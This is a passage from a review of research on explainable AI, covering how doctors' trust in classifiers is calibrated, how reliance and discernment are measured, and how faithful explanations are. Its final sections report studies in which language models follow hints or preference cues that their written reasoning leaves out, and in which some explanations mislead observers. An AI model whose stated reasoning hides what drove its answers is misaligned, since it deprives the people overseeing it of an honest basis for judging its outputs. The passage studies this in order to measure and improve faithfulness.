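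Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations rarely put a doctor in the position of the experienced user. A coloured patch on one photograph does not show how often the classifier is right, and test results show this much better. Besides, studying an explanation is itself a way of monitoring the system. In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with a classifier about a skin lesion but hesitates because it is more accurate on average than doctors with his experience. The highlighting then shows that the influential pixels lie far from the lesion, so he follows his own judgment. The explanation helps because he uses it to monitor the system more closely and reject its output.

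Here the doctor and the system became more reliable as a pair. The same is true of the classifier that was right half the time, because knowing about the lighting improved the doctor's decisions without changing the classifier. Ferrario and Loi therefore suggest that explanations may support a patient's trust in the pair, even though they do not support the doctor's trust in the system. Oddly, this means patients can trust AI in medicine partly because doctors do not trust it completely.

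One objection is that developers use explanations to find faults before a system reaches any doctor. Ferrario and Loi reply that the improved system must still pass tests, and that the results justify trust however the developers found the faults. A better objection is that checking now can justify less checking later. Suppose a doctor studies the highlighting for 200 moles and finds that the classifier attends to the mole in well-lit photographs and often to the background in dark ones. She seems to have some reason to check the well-lit ones less closely in future. Ferrario and Loi hold that only a separate evaluation of the system's reliability could justify this. But their own experienced user got his grounds by identifying error patterns and discussing the system's internal logic with engineers, and explanations could help with both. Their argument shows that the explanation of a single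 case seldom justifies less checking, but it leaves open whether a doctor can learn when to check by studying many explanations.

*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* extends the argument to what happens once people trust a system. If trusting a system means no longer questioning its reliability, a doctor who trusts it will not study the explanations meant to help her catch its errors. The paper suggests that some people might trust the system while others scrutinise it. The conflict is milder if trust only means believing the system is reliable and accepting some risk, since a doctor can believe that nine diagnoses in ten are right and still look for the wrong one, though she may not have time.

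Ferrario and Loi also argued in 2022 that explanations can substitute for evidence about the doctor and system together, because large amounts of test data on such pairs did not exist. Experiments like the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues now measure how accurate physicians are with a system's help, although they use clinical questions rather than live patients. Where such evidence is good, patients have less need to rely on explanations in its place.

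### Whether evidence of reliability is enough

If tests reveal more about reliability than explanations do, perhaps nobody needs explanations to trust a system. Computational reliabilism takes roughly this position, and Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, present it as the main rival to making systems transparent. It holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm gives scientifically valid outputs more often than not. *Beyond transparency* (2025) stresses that the grounds for thinking an algorithm does so lie outside it, in such things as methods, performance measures and the competence of experts.

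Durán and Pozzi raise two objections to explanations. First, researchers often produce an explanation with another algorithm, such as LIME, which may be biased or may serve the interests of whoever supplies it. To check that algorithm, they would need another, and so on, until they take one on faith or reach one that people can inspect themselves. Second, seeing how a system reached an output doesn't establish that the output is right. An explanation may show that a classifier called a mole a melanoma because it was asymmetrical and wider than 6 mm, but the doctor may still not know whether the mole is a melanoma.

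Reliabilists look for three kinds of evidence instead: the system's technical performance, its basis in established science, and its survival of debate among scientists and others who have a stake in it. One such debate began when a system from BenevolentAI identified the drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team behind the system then urged caution for those patients. Durán and Pozzi think this exchange helped justify the recommendation without anyone having to look inside the system. Medicine has long worked in a similar way. Cheon (2025) notes in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* that people can justifiably trust a pill whose mechanism nobody understands if tests have shown it to be safe and effective.

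In the terms of Jacovi and colleagues, a reliabilist accepts extrinsic trust and sees little need for intrinsic trust. This leaves open whether knowing how a system reasons ever adds anything to a good record. Durán and Pozzi acknowledge that a reliable system remains reliable by definition even when it tells a patient with cancer that he is healthy, which is a weakness of the view. They also admit that researchers may have only a few pieces of evidence about a system and give them too much weight.

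*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects more specifically that a doctor can use reliability to decide whom to believe only when either she or the system is demonstrably better, and that such cases are rare and hard to establish. Their frequency will change as systems improve, but the objection holds whenever the doctor and the system are close in reliability. Suppose that a classifier is right about 90% of moles and the doctor about 85%, and that their errors are independent. When one says "harmless" and the other says "melanoma", the classifier will be right only about 61% of the time, which is weak grounds for cancelling a biopsy. An explanation adds most to a good record in cases like this, where highlighting that lies far from the mole could settle the disagreement.

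A reliabilist can accept this and still ask for evidence that explanations have that effect. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity, in which a person and a system together do better than either would alone, as one more indicator of reliability. If doctors who see explanations make better decisions than doctors who don't, that is evidence about the whole process that produces the diagnosis, including the explanations.

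Cheon objects on behalf of people affected by decisions, such as a rejected loan applicant who wants to know that the process was fair. A good overall record does not establish that. Durán and Pozzi themselves mention a classifier that reportedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with 95% accuracy. However accurate the classifier was, no judge could justly sentence someone because of the curve of his mouth. Reliabilists can reply that fairness can also be tested from outside, for example by comparing results for different races. But comparing groups does not show whether one applicant was refused on acceptable grounds. The case for relying on test results alone is therefore stronger in medicine, where Cheon accepts that accuracy may take priority over explanation, than in courts or lending, where people are owed reasons.

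### Whether anyone can trust a machine

All of this assumes that trust is only a belief and an accepted risk. Some philosophers, whose arguments Durán and Pozzi survey, also require goodwill or commitment, which machines lack. People feel let down when a car fails to start but betrayed when a friend gives away a secret, which suggests that trusting the friend involves more than relying on her. Mark Ryan, one of these philosophers, would therefore replace the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". Joanna Bryson adds a practical worry that companies will use talk of trustworthy machines to blame the machines for failures.

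Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, argue that machines don't need to be trustworthy in this demanding sense. To trust someone, they say, is to expect her to do the right thing for the right reasons, and no present machine can recognise a reason as right. Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child mistreatment for child welfare staff. A score above a threshold makes an investigation mandatory. In other cases the staff decide, and they may have information the tool lacks, for instance that two parents in a custody dispute keep reporting each other. Dorsch and Deroy argue that the staff need to know how reliable the score is, and that designers can show them a measure such as the F1-score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases that the tool finds. They cite findings that such measures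 improve calibration. But one figure for the whole tool can't show which scores to doubt, so this proposal has the same limit as calibration to a system's average accuracy.

Other philosophers have widened the concept of trust to fit machines. Philip Nickel holds that a doctor trusts a diagnostic system when she gives it discretion over something that matters and expects it to work as it should. He places the moral responsibility for a failure on the system's designers. Critics reply that the doctor is then really trusting the designers. C. Thi Nguyen describes trust as relying on something without questioning it, as a climber can rely on a rope.

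Whether "trust" is the right word for the doctor's attitude to the classifier makes little difference to the causal definition of warrant. If we call it confidence instead, it may still depend on how well the classifier works or on how good the screen looks, and an explanation can still strengthen either connection.

Giving up the word "trust" would also make it harder to talk about distrust, though. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, notes that opponents of trust in machines have overlooked this consequence. If a classifier is not the sort of thing that anyone can trust, no one can distrust it either, and a doctor who says that she distrusts it is speaking loosely. Calling it unreliable instead would describe the classifier rather than her attitude towards it, since she might know that it is unreliable and still follow it because the waiting room is full.

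## How calibrated trust and reliance are measured

### The gap between expected and actual accuracy

Calibration is easiest to measure when people state their trust as an expected accuracy. If the doctor expects the mole classifier to be right 90% of the time and it is right 80% of the time, then

gap = expected accuracy − actual accuracy = 90% − 80% = 10 points.

A positive gap means she trusts the classifier too much, and a negative gap means she trusts it too little. Researchers who average over many people should take the absolute value of each gap first. Otherwise, ten doctors whose trust is 20 points too high and ten whose trust is 20 points too low would average to zero and look perfectly calibrated.

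Trust scales make the comparison harder. A score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 is 75% of the way up, but someone who gives that score to agree that a system is dependable doesn't necessarily expect it to be right 75% of the time.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of rating to test whether the way people are introduced to a system affects their calibration. The 418 participants, who were in the UK and mostly had no medical knowledge, saw 15 predictions from a skin lesion classifier. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a map of the pixels that influenced it and a reliability score for how familiar the image was to the classifier. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy on sliders from 0 to 100, and filled in a trust questionnaire at the end.

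Beforehand, each participant had received one of five introductions. One contained no examples, one showed two confident predictions, one showed two unconfident predictions, and one showed a prediction of each kind. The fifth showed the same mixed pair and warned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same. Ventura and colleagues then measured how far the ratings lay from six benchmarks, including the classifier's accuracy on the cases each participant had seen.

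Ventura and colleagues conclude in their summary that only disclosing limitations reliably affected calibration, and only in the case ratings. "Reliably" seems too strong. Compared with the introduction without examples, the warning made a significant difference for three of the six benchmarks when participants rated trust, and for four when they estimated accuracy. The researchers themselves call the differences inconsistent. The best test of the warning is to compare the same mixed pair of examples with and without it, and they found no significant difference there.

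The 15 cases that participants saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well their trust was calibrated, while the introductions added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with a system matters more than what people hear about it in advance. But some of that 31% may result from how calibration is calculated. Even if everyone rated their trust at 70 for every case, the gap between rating and performance would be larger for a set of cases on which the classifier did badly. The cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising, since participants did not learn the true diagnoses.

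Participants hardly distinguished between trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.93 between the three ratings. This may be partly because they answered three similar questions in a row, but it suggests that a slider labelled "trust" will mostly record how accurate people think the system is.

The benchmarks described a whole set of cases, so even a perfect match would not show that participants trusted the right predictions more than the wrong ones. To find that out, researchers have to separate the cases the system got right from those it got wrong.

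### Following right and wrong outputs

Two rates describe how a person uses a system's advice. H is the share of right outputs that she follows, and F is the share of wrong outputs that she follows. F measures overreliance and 1 − H measures underreliance. The difference is her discernment:

discernment = H − F.

Error recovery is the share of wrong outputs for which the user reaches the right answer. In a yes/no decision, rejecting a wrong output always gives the right answer, so error recovery is 1 − F, where F is the share of wrong outputs she follows. With more options, she might reject one wrong diagnosis and choose another, so error recovery can be lower than 1 − F.

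Suppose the classifier labels 100 moles as harmless or suspicious and is right about 80 of them. The doctor works without an explanation, then with explanation A, then with explanation B. The last row is for someone who follows a random 80% of the outputs.

| | H | F | Outputs followed | Correct decisions | Discernment | Error recovery | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 64 | 68 | 30 points | 60% | 0.78 |
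| Explanation A | 90% | 80% | 88 | 76 | 10 points | 20% | 0.44 |
| Explanation B | 85% | 20% | 72 | 84 | 65 points | 80% | 1.88 |
| Random following | 80% | 80% | 80 | 68 | 0 points | 20% | 0 |

Without an explanation, the doctor follows 56 of the 80 right outputs and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so she makes 68 correct decisions. With explanation A she makes 76, even though she is much worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Her total rises because she follows more outputs and most outputs are right. She would make 80 correct decisions if she ignored the explanation and always followed the classifier. She does better than the classifier alone only with explanation B.

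The random follower matches the classifier's accuracy on average, since he follows it 80% of the time and it is right 80% of the time. Yet he makes only 68 correct decisions, because he follows 64 right outputs and rejects 4 wrong ones. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the general formula. If a system is right in a share p of yes/no cases, and someone who cannot tell its right outputs from its wrong ones follows a share r, then

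expected accuracy = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × r.

Discernment adds 2p(1 − p) × (H − F) to this. When p is 80%, each extra point of following adds 0.6 points of accuracy, and each extra point of discernment adds 0.32. With explanation A, the doctor gains 14.4 points by following more and loses 6.4 through weaker discernment, a net gain of 8 points. With explanation B, she gains 4.8 points by following more and 11.2 through better discernment.

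The gain from explanation A depends on the classifier being accurate. If it were right about only 50 of the 100 moles and the doctor's two rates stayed the same, explanation A would reduce her correct decisions from 65 to 55, while explanation B would still raise them to about 83. A study that reports only accuracy can therefore make an explanation look helpful when it only persuades people to follow an accurate system.

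Something similar can happen with scores that researchers call "appropriate reliance". In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against treating the higher score as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

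The last column of the table comes from signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise. Suppose that every output gives the doctor an impression of how likely it is to be right, and that she follows it if the impression is strong enough. Right outputs will make a stronger impression on average, and d′ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

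d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(40%) is −0.25. Without an explanation, d′ is z(70%) − z(40%), which is 0.78 when calculated from unrounded values.

When the doctor merely becomes more willing to follow outputs, H − F can shrink, but d′ stays the same. If she kept her original d′ of 0.78 but followed 90% of right outputs, she would follow about 69% of wrong ones, and her discernment would fall from 30 points to 21. So nearly half of the fall to 10 points under explanation A could come from greater willingness alone. The fall in d′ to 0.44 shows that her ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones has weakened too. However, d′ assumes that the impressions follow two normal curves of equal width. It also has no finite value for someone who follows every right output, which is common when a study includes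 only a few cases.

### Comparing first and final answers

Another limitation of H is that it counts agreement as following. If the doctor had already decided that a mole was harmless before she saw the classifier's matching result, she may not have relied on it at all. Many researchers therefore ask for an answer both before and after the advice. When the answers are numbers, they can calculate what Scharowski and colleagues describe as weight of advice, or how far a person moves towards the advice. A doctor who first puts the chance of melanoma at 20%, sees the system's estimate of 60% and settles on 30% has moved a quarter of the way, a weight of advice of 0.25. Weight of advice measures how much she relied on the system, but not whether she was right to do so.

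Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates that take the right answer into account. Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the system was right:

relative AI reliance = cases in which she switches to the right answer ÷ all such cases.

Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which she was right at first and the system was wrong:

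relative self-reliance = cases in which she keeps the right answer ÷ all such cases.

Suppose the doctor alone is right about 70 of the 100 moles, and her errors are independent of the classifier's. She will be wrong and the classifier right about 24 moles, and she will be right and the classifier wrong about 14. If she switches to the classifier's answer on 12 of the 24 and keeps her own on 7 of the 14, both rates are 50%. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the 62 moles on which she and the classifier agree, because nobody can observe whose judgment she relied on when both gave the same answer. Older measures would include the 6 moles that both got wrong and count them as overreliance if she kept her answer.

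The two rates have to be read together. In a yes/no task, relative AI reliance is how often people switch when the advice is right, and 100% minus relative self-reliance is how often they switch when it is wrong. The doctor in the example switches half the time either way, so when the advice contradicts her initial answer, she does not distinguish right advice from wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. All of them gave a first answer and then saw a classifier's prediction, and half also saw highlighting made with LIME. Participants earned 12 cents per correct decision.

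| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.59% | 38.87% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.87% | 69.45% |
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Highlighting made people more willing to accept correct advice (p = 0.05) but did not significantly affect how often they resisted wrong advice. Trust ratings were almost the same with and without highlighting, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed this effect.

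People who saw only the verdict switched in about 30% of cases when it was right and about 28% when it was wrong, so they were mostly keeping their first answers. This suggests that they could not recognise wrong advice without explanations, although Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 71.87% as a sign that they could. With highlighting, the figures were about 39% and 31%, and this 8-point difference is a real but small improvement. Participants who saw highlighting raised their accuracy by about 2.5 points after the advice, to 56%, while the others lost about 1.6 points. The classifier was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews so that it classified only half of those shown correctly, and the same change in behaviour could affect accuracy differently elsewhere.

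*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also showed why both rates are needed. Explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than highlighting alone, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

Asking people for an answer before showing them the advice has become standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, and 20 of them did this. Schoeffer and colleagues object that people in many real jobs see the advice before they have decided anything, and that a first answer can act as an anchor. A doctor who has just typed "melanoma" may be reluctant to change it, so asking first can reduce the reliance the experiment is meant to measure. They describe work by Tejeda and colleagues, who instead used a statistical model to infer how people relied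 on advice.

### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

With explanation A, the doctor makes 24 mistakes by rejecting 8 correct outputs and following 16 wrong ones. Her main fault seems to be overreliance, but she would make only 20 mistakes if she always followed the classifier, which suggests that she relies on it too little.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that such contradictions arise because the usual definition of appropriate reliance does not separate how often people follow a system from how well they choose when to follow it. The definition also depends on results, so a doctor who sensibly follows a diagnosis that is 95% likely to be right has overrelied if the diagnosis turns out to be wrong.

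Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as how often she follows the system when it disagrees with her own answer. They then compare her score with what an ideal decision-maker could achieve. For example, the doctor who gave first answers disagrees with the classifier about 38 moles. She follows it in 19 of those cases, 12 of them correctly, and keeps her own right answer in 7 others. She and the classifier also both judged 56 moles correctly at first, so she makes 75 correct decisions in total.

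The baseline is the better of always following the classifier and never following it, which is 80. The benchmark is the score of someone who makes the best possible choice between the two answers in every case, given the information available. If we assume that careful study would always show which answer was right, the benchmark is 94. Finally, there is the best score that anyone could get while following the classifier in exactly 19 of the 38 disagreements. Such a person would follow it in 19 of the 24 cases where it was right and never where it was wrong, and so would make 89 correct decisions. The two losses are then

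reliance loss = (94 − 89) ÷ (94 − 80) = 0.36

discrimination loss = (89 − 75) ÷ (94 − 80) = 1.0.

Researchers can compare different tasks by dividing by 14, the most that combining the two answers could add to the baseline. The doctor misses 19 correct decisions, 5 by following the classifier too seldom and 14 by following it in the wrong cases. Advising the doctor to trust the classifier more would do little about those 14. The method can also use payoffs instead of correct decisions, which matters when missing a melanoma is much worse than doing a needless biopsy.

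Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered LSAT questions with the help of a system about as accurate as they were. Explanations had improved people's answers when the system was right and worsened them when it was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the system too often, but that almost all of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce the loss from either problem. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should show where a system tends to succeed or fail, since describing how it reached an output, as LIME does, may not help people decide whether to follow it.

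They also reanalysed Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, in which the system was so much better than the participants that an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' opinions. Such an experiment can show whether people follow a good system, but little about whether they know when to reject it.

The benchmark is the weak point. Each review or question in these analyses was practically unique, so Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker in effect knew from the data which answer was right. Discrimination loss may therefore include mistakes that no real person could have avoided. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more cautious benchmark that grouped similar cases, and reached the same conclusions. Still, the size of the loss depends on how much an ideal person could have learned from the screen, which researchers can only estimate.

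### Changing the system

None of these measures shows whether trust is warranted, because a doctor can be well calibrated by luck. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing this directly by measuring people's trust in a system, changing how good the system really is, and measuring their trust again. Researchers can introduce faults, improve the predictions or replace the system with one that is always right.

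Since warrant is a matter of degree, it helps to divide the change in trust by the change in quality:

responsiveness = change in expected accuracy ÷ change in actual accuracy.

Suppose the classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% and the doctor's expectation falls from 90% to 75%. Her responsiveness is 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5. If she trusted the classifier because of its polished screen, her responsiveness would be 0. A value above 1 would mean that she overreacted. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunning and colleagues in which people relied too much on a highly skilled system and too little on a less skilled one.

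To judge an explanation, researchers also need a group that does not see it, as Miller proposed. Otherwise they cannot tell whether trust fell because of the explanation or because people noticed more mistakes. The explanation helped if responsiveness is closer to 1 in the group that saw it. The screen must look the same before and after the system's accuracy changes, and nobody should tell participants about the change. Participants also need to see enough cases to notice it, since a lucky run can hide a drop in accuracy.

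Jacovi and colleagues call this area of research underdeveloped but do not say why. One reason is probably the work involved, since the full test needs at least two versions of a system, two groups and two measurements of trust. No hospital could ethically give doctors a worse classifier for real patients, so the test has to use simulated cases. It is also hard to make a system worse in a realistic way. If researchers flip a random tenth of its outputs after producing the explanations, the explanations may not fit the flipped outputs, and people could spot faults that they would miss in a system that had learned the wrong pattern. Companies also have little reason to find out whether customers would keep trusting a worse version of the system they sell.

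Some experiments come close to measuring calibrated trust. In one, Schuff and colleagues added noise to their program, and people did not find it less predictable.

### Where the measures fall short

Every measure of calibration or discernment requires someone to know the right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. If a system advises someone to leave her job, no one can say whether she should count towards H or F. Even where a right answer exists, it may never be known. A doctor who cancels a biopsy might not find out for years whether the mole was harmless, and a bank does not learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid a loan.

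F is especially hard to measure for good systems, because it depends only on the few cases they get wrong. A doctor who followed 8 of 20 wrong outputs has an F of 40%, but her true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. Researchers can solve this by including more wrong outputs, as Schemmer and colleagues did, but this may make people more suspicious of the system than they would be in normal use.

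Most participants also have little at stake. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices such as crowd workers, and about a third of the experiments used a simulated system. Losing 12 cents on a hotel review gives people little reason to study an explanation closely. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people overrely less when a correct answer is worth more to them, so the overreliance rates found in such experiments may not carry over to a clinic. A comparison between two explanations may carry over better, but only if closer attention would change the results for both about equally.

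Studies need to measure both behaviour and attitudes, because neither is a good substitute for the other. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they would rely on a system followed its advice more often, but their stated intentions accounted for only about 18% of the variation in their behaviour.

Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, used a stricter test of behaviour. They had 360 people sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous, with a penalty for mistakes and up to £2 of their pay at stake. For each of 20 mushrooms, participants could decide for themselves or hand the decision to a system that was right about 80% of the time, without seeing its answer first. Many who said they trusted the system did not hand over their decisions accordingly. Their answers may still have been sincere, because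 someone who expects the system to be right 80% of the time has good reason to decide for herself when she is sure she recognises a mushroom.

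## The views that put truth to the system, or better decisions, before trust

Researchers measure calibration by studying the person who receives the explanation. Some critics think researchers should first check whether the explanation describes the system accurately. Other critics treat an explanation as information for someone making a decision, and judge it by how much it improves that decision.

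### Describing a system and persuading a user

Herman (2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*. A descriptive explanation matches the system as closely as its format allows. A persuasive explanation gives up some accuracy to suit its readers, for example by being shorter or closer to what they expect. In this sense, most explanations that people can read are persuasive, because someone has simplified them.

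Herman worries about researchers choosing between explanations by testing them on people. People trust a model more and understand it better when it matches their expectations, so these tests can reward an explanation for resembling what users already believe, even if those beliefs are wrong. Researchers then publish and copy the methods that score best, and the bias grows without anyone intending it.

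Herman's remedy is to build the most accurate explanation first and simplify it as a separate step. A designer might fit a decision tree with 40 levels of questions to the mole classifier, then cut everything below the tenth level. If the full tree agrees with the classifier on 97% of moles and the short one on 85%, the designer knows that simplifying the tree reduced agreement by 12 percentage points. A designer who aimed for accuracy and popularity at once could not tell how much each aim had compromised the other.

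Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give a reason to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the system's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may act on a reason that played no part in the prediction, which they think may be the worst case.

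Those who put faithfulness first conclude that people's opinions of an explanation are no evidence that it is faithful. Anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation by reading it would already understand the system. Comparing it with explanations written by people doesn't help either, because people write down what ought to have produced the output, which may not be what did. If a classifier labels a melanoma harmless because of a sticker at the edge of the photograph, a faithful explanation will point to the sticker. It should look absurd, because a sticker is an absurd basis for a diagnosis.

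Good decisions don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a display that highlights random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this display, because the highlights would look sensible when the classifier was right. But the highlights would always misrepresent which words had mattered to the classifier.

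### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Nobody can look up the true reason for an output and compare it with the explanation. Researchers instead test for things that should follow if the explanation is faithful. If highlighting marks the parts of the input that mattered, then removing those parts should change the output, and keeping only those parts should preserve it. This gives two scores:

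comprehensiveness = probability from the whole input − probability without the highlighted part

sufficiency = probability from the whole input − probability from the highlighted part alone.

Suppose the classifier gives a 90% probability that a mole is harmless, and the highlighting covers the mole's border. The probability falls to 40% when the border is greyed out, and to 85% when only the border is visible. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 50 points, and sufficiency is the second, 5 points. This is a good result because faithful highlighting should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency scores.

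The test can mislead when parts of the input do not contribute independently. If a regular border and an even colour are each enough for a verdict of "harmless", removing the border will change nothing, even though the classifier used it. A photograph with a grey hole is also unlike anything the classifier learned from, so the hole itself may cause the drop.

Researchers usually judge a stand-in model by how often its outputs match the system's. This assumes that models with the same outputs produce them in the same way, which can be false. A stand-in that relied on the animals' ears would agree perfectly with Ribeiro and colleagues' snow detector as long as every wolf stood in snow.

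Another test is to damage the system and check whether the explanation changes. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced a model's learned parameters with random ones. Some highlighting methods still produced similar pictures, so those pictures could not have depended much on what the model had learned.

Afroogh and colleagues also describe a study of a system that assigned scanning protocols in neuroradiology. Removing the words highlighted by the explanation sharply reduced the system's performance, but experts found that the highlighting often missed the clinically decisive words. Afroogh and colleagues take this as a sign that the highlighting misrepresented the system's reasoning. They concede that the system itself may have used the wrong words, in which case the highlighting was faithful and exposed a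 fault in the system. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, the experts' finding counts against the system's reasoning at least as much as against the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail such tests somewhere, because an explanation simpler than the system must leave something out. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which systems, tasks and inputs. A hospital could then use highlighting for well-lit photographs, where it had passed the tests, and switch it off for dark ones.

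### Whether language models state what drove their answers

Removing words is a poor way to test the written explanations of language models. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that deleting a comma can change a model's answer, while deleting every emotional word from a review may not change how the model classifies the review's sentiment. A model can also give different answers to the same question on different runs.

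Many researchers therefore add a hint to the question instead. The hint points to a wrong answer, and they collect the cases in which the model switches to that answer when the hint is added. In these cases the hint evidently affected the answer, so a faithful explanation should mention it. *Lie to Me* (2026) traces the method to experiments in which models followed cues that their written reasoning never mentioned. A later study found that reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, were substantially more faithful than other models, though it tested only one kind of hint.

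The percentages from such tests depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, took 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer of one of 12 models, and classified each in three ways. A search for telltale phrases classified 74.4% as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases without such phrases raised this to 82.6%. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer and classified 69.7% as faithful.

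The gap was widest, at 97.3% against 53.9%, for hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with people. A model can mention that a professor favours answer B and then argue for B on other grounds. This passes a test of whether the model mentioned the hint, but not a test of whether its answer depended on the hint. One model ranked first of the 12 by the panel's count and seventh by Claude's. A single figure, such as the widely quoted 39% for the model DeepSeek-R1, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the method behind it. But even by the most generous count, the reasoning left out the hint in about one case in six.

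The faithfulness of a model's written reasoning also varies with circumstances. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports 5,100 test cases in which the cue was someone's preference, stated or implied, in either the user's message or a software tool's output. Models followed the cue without mentioning it more often in some of these conditions than in others, and neither of two changes to the instructions reliably removed the differences. The tasks needed little reasoning, so models may not have relied on the written steps. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) found more faithful reasoning in languages with less training text, which would make sense if models depend more on their written steps when they cannot recall an answer.

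Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, asked whether a reader can tell which written steps mattered. They stopped a model's reasoning at each step, let the model finish 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is then

importance = chance of the same answer after the step − chance before it.

In one geometry problem, two steps looked like routine self-checks. One didn't change the chance of a correct answer, while the other uncovered a sign error in a point's position and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Steps that shifted the chance by more than 10 percentage points were rare, making up about 2% of all steps for the smallest model. Language models trained to find such steps did fairly well on wrong solutions, where 55% to 60% of their most confident picks were correct on familiar kinds of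 problem. On right solutions, 8% to 16% of those picks were correct.

The readers in this experiment were models, and the reasoning came from small models working mostly on mathematics. A mathematician might do better. A step with no measured importance may still be logically necessary, if the model would have worked it out anyway on every run. Even so, a doctor who reads a persuasive chain of steps behind a correct diagnosis shouldn't assume she can see which step determined it.

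The best evidence in favour of written reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the system will do in similar cases. They had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted the answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

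gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (100% − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 of the 20 points possible, or 30%. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models, including stronger ones, that had given the same answer. Models therefore seem to have some access to the process behind their answers, which counts against the argument of Herrewijnen and colleagues that they have none.

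But between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predicting models. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not intervening. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved. But most such cases did not involve sex or race. When models guessed people's incomes, misleading explanations more often involved changes in education and occupation. This suggests difficulty describing a complicated judgment more than an attempt to hide a bias. Newer models have replaced these, so the figures may have changed.

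*Position* (2026) describes a related test, which changes the factors cited as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. The paper proposes training models to pass this test. That could make their reasoning more faithful, but passing would then be weaker evidence of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls the whole matter an open problem because each test rests on its own assumptions and nobody can observe the decision process directly.

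### When a faithful explanation is unusable

A complete and accurate account of the mole classifier would be a list of millions of numbers. Afroogh and colleagues see a paradox, because a faithful account has so much detail that it overwhelms people, but one simple enough to follow gives them a false sense of understanding. Herrewijnen and colleagues agree that a faithful explanation can be too technical to act on, but they don't think this excuses an unfaithful one, because nobody can safely act on that either.

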